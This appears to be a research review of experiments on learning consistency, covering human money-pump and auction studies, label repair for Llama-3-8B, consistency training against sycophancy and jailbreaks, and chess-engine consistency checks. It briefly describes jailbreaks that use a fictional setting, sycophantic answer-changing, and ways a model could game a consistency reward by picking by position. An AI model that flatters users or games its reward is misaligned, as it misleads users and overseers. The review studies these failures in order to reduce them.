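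Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, tested whether consistency learned in one setting would carry over to another. After market-like discipline in the first, people stopped reversing their preferences in the second, where nobody could exploit them. This happened even when the choices were hypothetical and the prizes were experiences of nature, such as seeing a grizzly bear.

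People became consistent mainly by lowering their prices for the long shots, which leaves some doubt about what they had learned. Suppose someone prices a long shot at £5 and a safer bet at £3, but chooses the safer bet. Taking £2.50 off the price of every long shot makes their prices agree with their choice. But if they had preferred the long shot, the same change would create a contradiction. Loomes and colleagues describe a follow-up by Cherry and Shogren in which people who had been through the money pump also lowered their prices for unlikely prizes outside these tasks. So at least part of what carried over was a lower opinion of long shots.

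In the same follow-up, hypothetical examples of money pumps had similar effects without any real losses. People can evidently understand from an explanation why a contradiction would cost them money. Gradient descent on an episodic objective can't correct a contradiction until it lowers the reward in some episode, so these experiments may overstate how easily training would correct a simple agent. A language model trained on text about money pumps may be more like the human participants. None of these experiments involved training a machine to trade, with or without an exploiter.

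### Repeated markets without a money pump

Loomes and colleagues tested whether ordinary trading would also remove reversals. They had 175 students buy and sell the two bets in groups of five or seven. Each auction had six rounds, and the median bid or asking price set the market price. After each round, the students learned the price and whether they had traded, but nobody played out a bet until the end of the session. Before then, each student also chose once between the two bets.

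The table compares this choice with the prices that the same students gave in the first and last rounds.

| Prices from | Usual reversal, round 1 | Usual reversal, round 6 | Opposite reversal, round 1 | Opposite reversal, round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling auctions | 49 | 42 | 10 | 19 |
| Buying auctions | 39 | 41 | 10 | 12 |

In the selling auctions, the usual reversal became slightly less common, but the opposite one became more common, and the total rose from 59 to 61. In the buying auctions, the total rose from 49 to 53. Among the students whose prices were close to the market price, 38 per cent made one reversal or the other in the first round of the selling auctions, and the same share did so in the last.

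The same auctions did reduce another inconsistency, people's tendency to ask more for a bet than they would pay for it. The average gap fell from £1.46 to £0.53 for the long shot and from £0.60 to £0.40 for the safer bet. The corresponding gaps in market prices fell to £0.20 and £0.15, neither significantly different from zero.

An auction penalises some errors but not others. Suppose someone thinks a bet is worth £3 but bids £5. If the market price is £4, they buy the bet and lose £1 by their own valuation. If the price is £5.50, they don't buy, and if it is £2.50, they pay less than they think the bet is worth. The overbid loses them money only when the price falls between their valuation and their bid.

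Each auction also covered only one bet, so bidding didn't require students to compare the two. A student could price the long shot above the safer bet, later choose the safer bet, and lose nothing by being inconsistent. The auctions might still have corrected the overpricing behind many reversals, but the students saw only market prices, which were also high. Even in the last round, students asked an average of £4.14 for a long shot with an average payout of £3.42.

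Reversals have declined in at least one earlier experiment without a money pump, but Loomes and colleagues suspect that the rules of its second-price selling auction caused the decline. In such an auction, the second-lowest asking price sets the market price. People tend to move their own prices towards the last market price, which here means lowering them. They lower the price of the long shot most because they are less sure what it is worth, so some reversals disappear. An experimenter who only counted reversals could mistake this imitation of the market price for learning from losses.

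### Experience in real markets

List (2003) studied sports card traders and, as Loomes and colleagues report, found that the gap between buying and selling prices was smallest among those with the most trading experience. Trading may make people more consistent, or inconsistent traders may lose money and leave, in which case the remaining traders would be more consistent without any individual having changed. Experience didn't remove every anomaly, since List had found a year earlier that professional card dealers sometimes valued an offer less when it included more.

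A better test gives people market experience instead of letting them choose it. List and Millimet (2005), in *Bounding the Impact of Market Experience on Rationality*, ran such a test as a field experiment with more than 380 people aged 6 to 18. They measured rationality with the generalised axiom of revealed preference, which rules out cycles among choices made under different budgets. Because some participants didn't comply, they estimated bounds on the effect of experience. List and Millimet (2004), in *The Market*, report considerable evidence that markets make people more rational. But even this kind of test can't isolate the effect of the penalty, because market experience includes practice and information as well as losses.

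### Training on labels without cycles

Developers can put consistency into a language model's training data. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to judge which of two summaries is better. They flipped 10 per cent of the human labels at random to add contradictions, then trained one copy of the model on these noisy labels and another on labels they had repaired.

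Their method, REPAIR, gives each summary a score equal to its wins minus its losses, divided by its number of comparisons. It ranks the summaries by score and writes new labels to match. Suppose people preferred A to B, B to C, C to A, and A to D. A scores ⅓, B and C both score 0, and D scores −1. The repaired labels keep A over B and A over D, reverse C over A, and drop the comparison between B and C, which are now tied. They also add B over D and C over D, two pairs that nobody had compared.

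All figures in the table are percentages. The first column gives the share of sets of five summaries in which the preferences contained no cycle. Coin tosses would give 11.7 per cent. The third column shows how often the model's answer to "which is worse?" agreed with its answer to "which is better?"

| Training | No cycle among five | Same answer in both orders | "Worse" agrees with "better" | Agrees with people |
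|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1 | 70.2 | 63.8 | 64.3 |
| Noisy labels | 91.9 | 88.4 | 61.0 | 70.3 |
| Repaired labels | 95.4 | 91.2 | 60.8 | 70.1 |
| Repaired labels, with "worse" questions | 95.2 | 90.5 | 87.9 | 69.7 |

The model trained on noisy labels provides a comparison that the human money-pump experiments lack. Transitivity rose by 14.3 points after training on repaired labels, but it also rose by 10.8 points after training on labels with contradictions. Random label flips are unrelated to the text of the summaries, so a network that learns what good summaries have in common will tend to ignore them. Contradictions that reflect real disagreement between raters might be harder to ignore.

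The repaired labels still seem to have helped. Their advantage over the noisy labels was only 3.5 points, which would not be convincing on its own, because the same untrained model's score varied by about as much between evaluations (81.1 in this one and 84.7 in another). But Liu and colleagues found a similar advantage in two more comparisons. When they gave both models the same amount of data, transitivity was 92.4 per cent with noisy labels and 96.3 with repaired ones. When the models ranked documents, it was 86.7 per cent with noisy labels and 91.3 with repaired ones, up from 74.2 without training.

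None of these models had a separate penalty for cycles. Each label penalised one wrong answer, like the rewards in the earlier example with payoffs of 3, 2 and 1.

The improvement carried over to summaries the model hadn't seen in training, but not to a different form of the question. When Liu and colleagues asked which summary was worse, the model's answers agreed with its earlier ones only 60.8 per cent of the time, slightly less than before training. Random answers would agree half the time. Agreement improved only when the training data included "worse" questions, even though the two questions are logically equivalent.

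It isn't clear whether the gains would remain if the models reasoned before answering. Liu and colleagues found that reasoning lowered the transitivity of nearly all their untrained models, in one case from 94.8 to 74.0 per cent. They suggest that a model which reasons separately about each pair may apply a different standard each time. Most of the newer models that Ajayi and colleagues tested had fewer reversals with reasoning, so reasoning may reduce consistency mainly in older models, or on the kind of question Liu and colleagues used.

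### Training a model to match its own answers

Labels that fit one ranking specify which answer the model should give, while consistency training requires only that the model give the same answer to two versions of a prompt. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) used this method to make models ignore irrelevant parts of a prompt. In sycophancy, a model changes its answer to agree with the user. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to answer a harmful request by adding something to the prompt, such as a fictional setting.

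Their first method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), starts with a plain question and records the model's answer, *y*. It then adds a misleading cue, such as a user's preference for a wrong answer, and trains the model to minimise

−log π(*y* | question with the cue).

This loss connects two contexts, unlike an ordinary episodic objective. It uses the answer to the plain question as the target for the question with the cue, so any disagreement between the two answers raises the loss.

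The second method, activation consistency training (ACT), penalises the squared difference between the model's internal activations on the two prompts, but only over the words at the end that both prompts share. Training on all positions made the models' behaviour diverge.

Before using ACT, Irpan and colleagues copied the model's internal activity on the plain prompt into its run on the prompt with the cue. Without this intervention, the small model Gemma 2 2B avoided sycophancy 49 per cent of the time. Copying at every layer raised this to 86 per cent, and copying at a single layer raised it to 65 per cent. The weights stayed the same, so these gains indicate the potential benefit of consistent internal activity rather than the effect of training.

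They then trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy about equally well, and neither lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The two largest Gemma models improved on MMLU by about two standard errors after BCT. BCT worked better than ACT against jailbreaks.

Irpan and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on answers from an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. This did worse than BCT on sycophancy and general knowledge, except that the smallest model tied on sycophancy. But training on the older model's answers also taught the models to resist the user's suggestion, so the comparison shows the benefit of using a model's own answers rather than the effect of removing the penalty. A model trained only on its own answers to plain questions would be a better control.

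The training questions came from three other question sets, so the reduction in sycophancy on MMLU shows that the models could apply what they learned to new questions, though the type of cue stayed the same. The jailbreak experiments used separate training data, so they don't show whether a model that learns to ignore a user's opinion also learns to ignore a fictional setting.

Consistency training can also preserve mistakes, because a model that answers the plain question wrongly is trained to give the same wrong answer when the cue is present. And because the suggestions in the training data were always wrong, a model could reduce its loss by learning to reject whatever the user suggests. Testing the model on questions where the user's suggestion is correct would reveal this.

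The method reduces context dependence but has no direct effect on cycles. The loss does not penalise a model that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, as long as those preferences are the same with and without the cue.

### What a direct reward for consistency might teach

Ajayi and colleagues suggest that their test with value ladders could supply a reward for training agents to be more coherent, but they didn't train any models with it.

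If a model were rewarded for win rates that never fall as an outcome improves, it could earn the full reward by ignoring the outcomes and always picking the first option listed. Averaged over both orders, it would choose every version of the outcome half the time, so its win rate would never fall. Rewarding it for picking the better of two versions in direct comparisons would help, but it could learn those comparisons and still choose by position whenever the alternative was not another version of the same outcome.

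A reward could instead penalise cycles themselves. Suppose the model picks A over B with probability *p*, B over C with probability *q*, and C over A with probability *r*. If the answers are independent, they form a cycle with probability

*pqr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)(1 − *r*).

The derivative of the probability of a cycle with respect to *r* is *p* + *q* − 1. If *p* is 0.9, *q* is 0.8 and *r* is 0.6, the probability of a cycle is 0.44, and its derivatives with respect to *p*, *q* and *r* are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. Gradient descent therefore weakens the choice of C over A fastest, and the model tends towards the ranking A, B, C.

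But the weakest of the three preferences needn't be the mistaken one. If C is the best option, the model should reverse its firm preference for B over C and keep its weak preference for C over A. The penalty on cycles doesn't favour this correction over others, because it is zero for every complete ranking. It would have to be combined with a reward for choosing well.

### Contradictions in a chess engine

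Competition can penalise inconsistency without anyone measuring it. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero learned by playing against itself, and its reward depended on each game's result. An engine that evaluates equivalent positions differently will sometimes choose a bad move and lose. Each game is an episode, so the loss occurs in the same episode as the mistake.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), by Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, tested how well this had worked by giving the engine pairs of positions that should have the same value, such as a position and a transformed version of it that doesn't affect play. The engine was usually consistent, but in a few cases its two evaluations differed widely. In one position from a master-level game, it recommended a rook move that gave White a chance to force checkmate.

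These contradictions are a form of context dependence, and they can also produce a cycle. Suppose the engine scores positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), and it gives a position 0.5 but its mirror image −0.1. If a third position scores 0.2, the engine prefers the first position to the third, and the third to the mirror image of the first. These preferences form a cycle if the mirror images count as the same position.

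The engine became more consistent as it searched more moves ahead, but only slowly. This doesn't isolate the effect of competition, because searching further also makes the evaluations more accurate, and accurate evaluations of equivalent positions have to agree. An engine trained without an opponent, for example to predict the results of recorded games, would have been a useful control.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr found more contradictions by searching for them than by sampling positions at random. The search also found a pair of evaluations that differed by more than 1, a larger gap than any in the random sample. This suggests why self-play had left some contradictions in place. A contradiction that turns a win into a loss in one game in 100,000 lowers the average result by only 0.00002. An opponent who could steer every game into that position would lower it by 2, but an engine playing against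 itself has no such opponent unless it happens to discover its own weakness.
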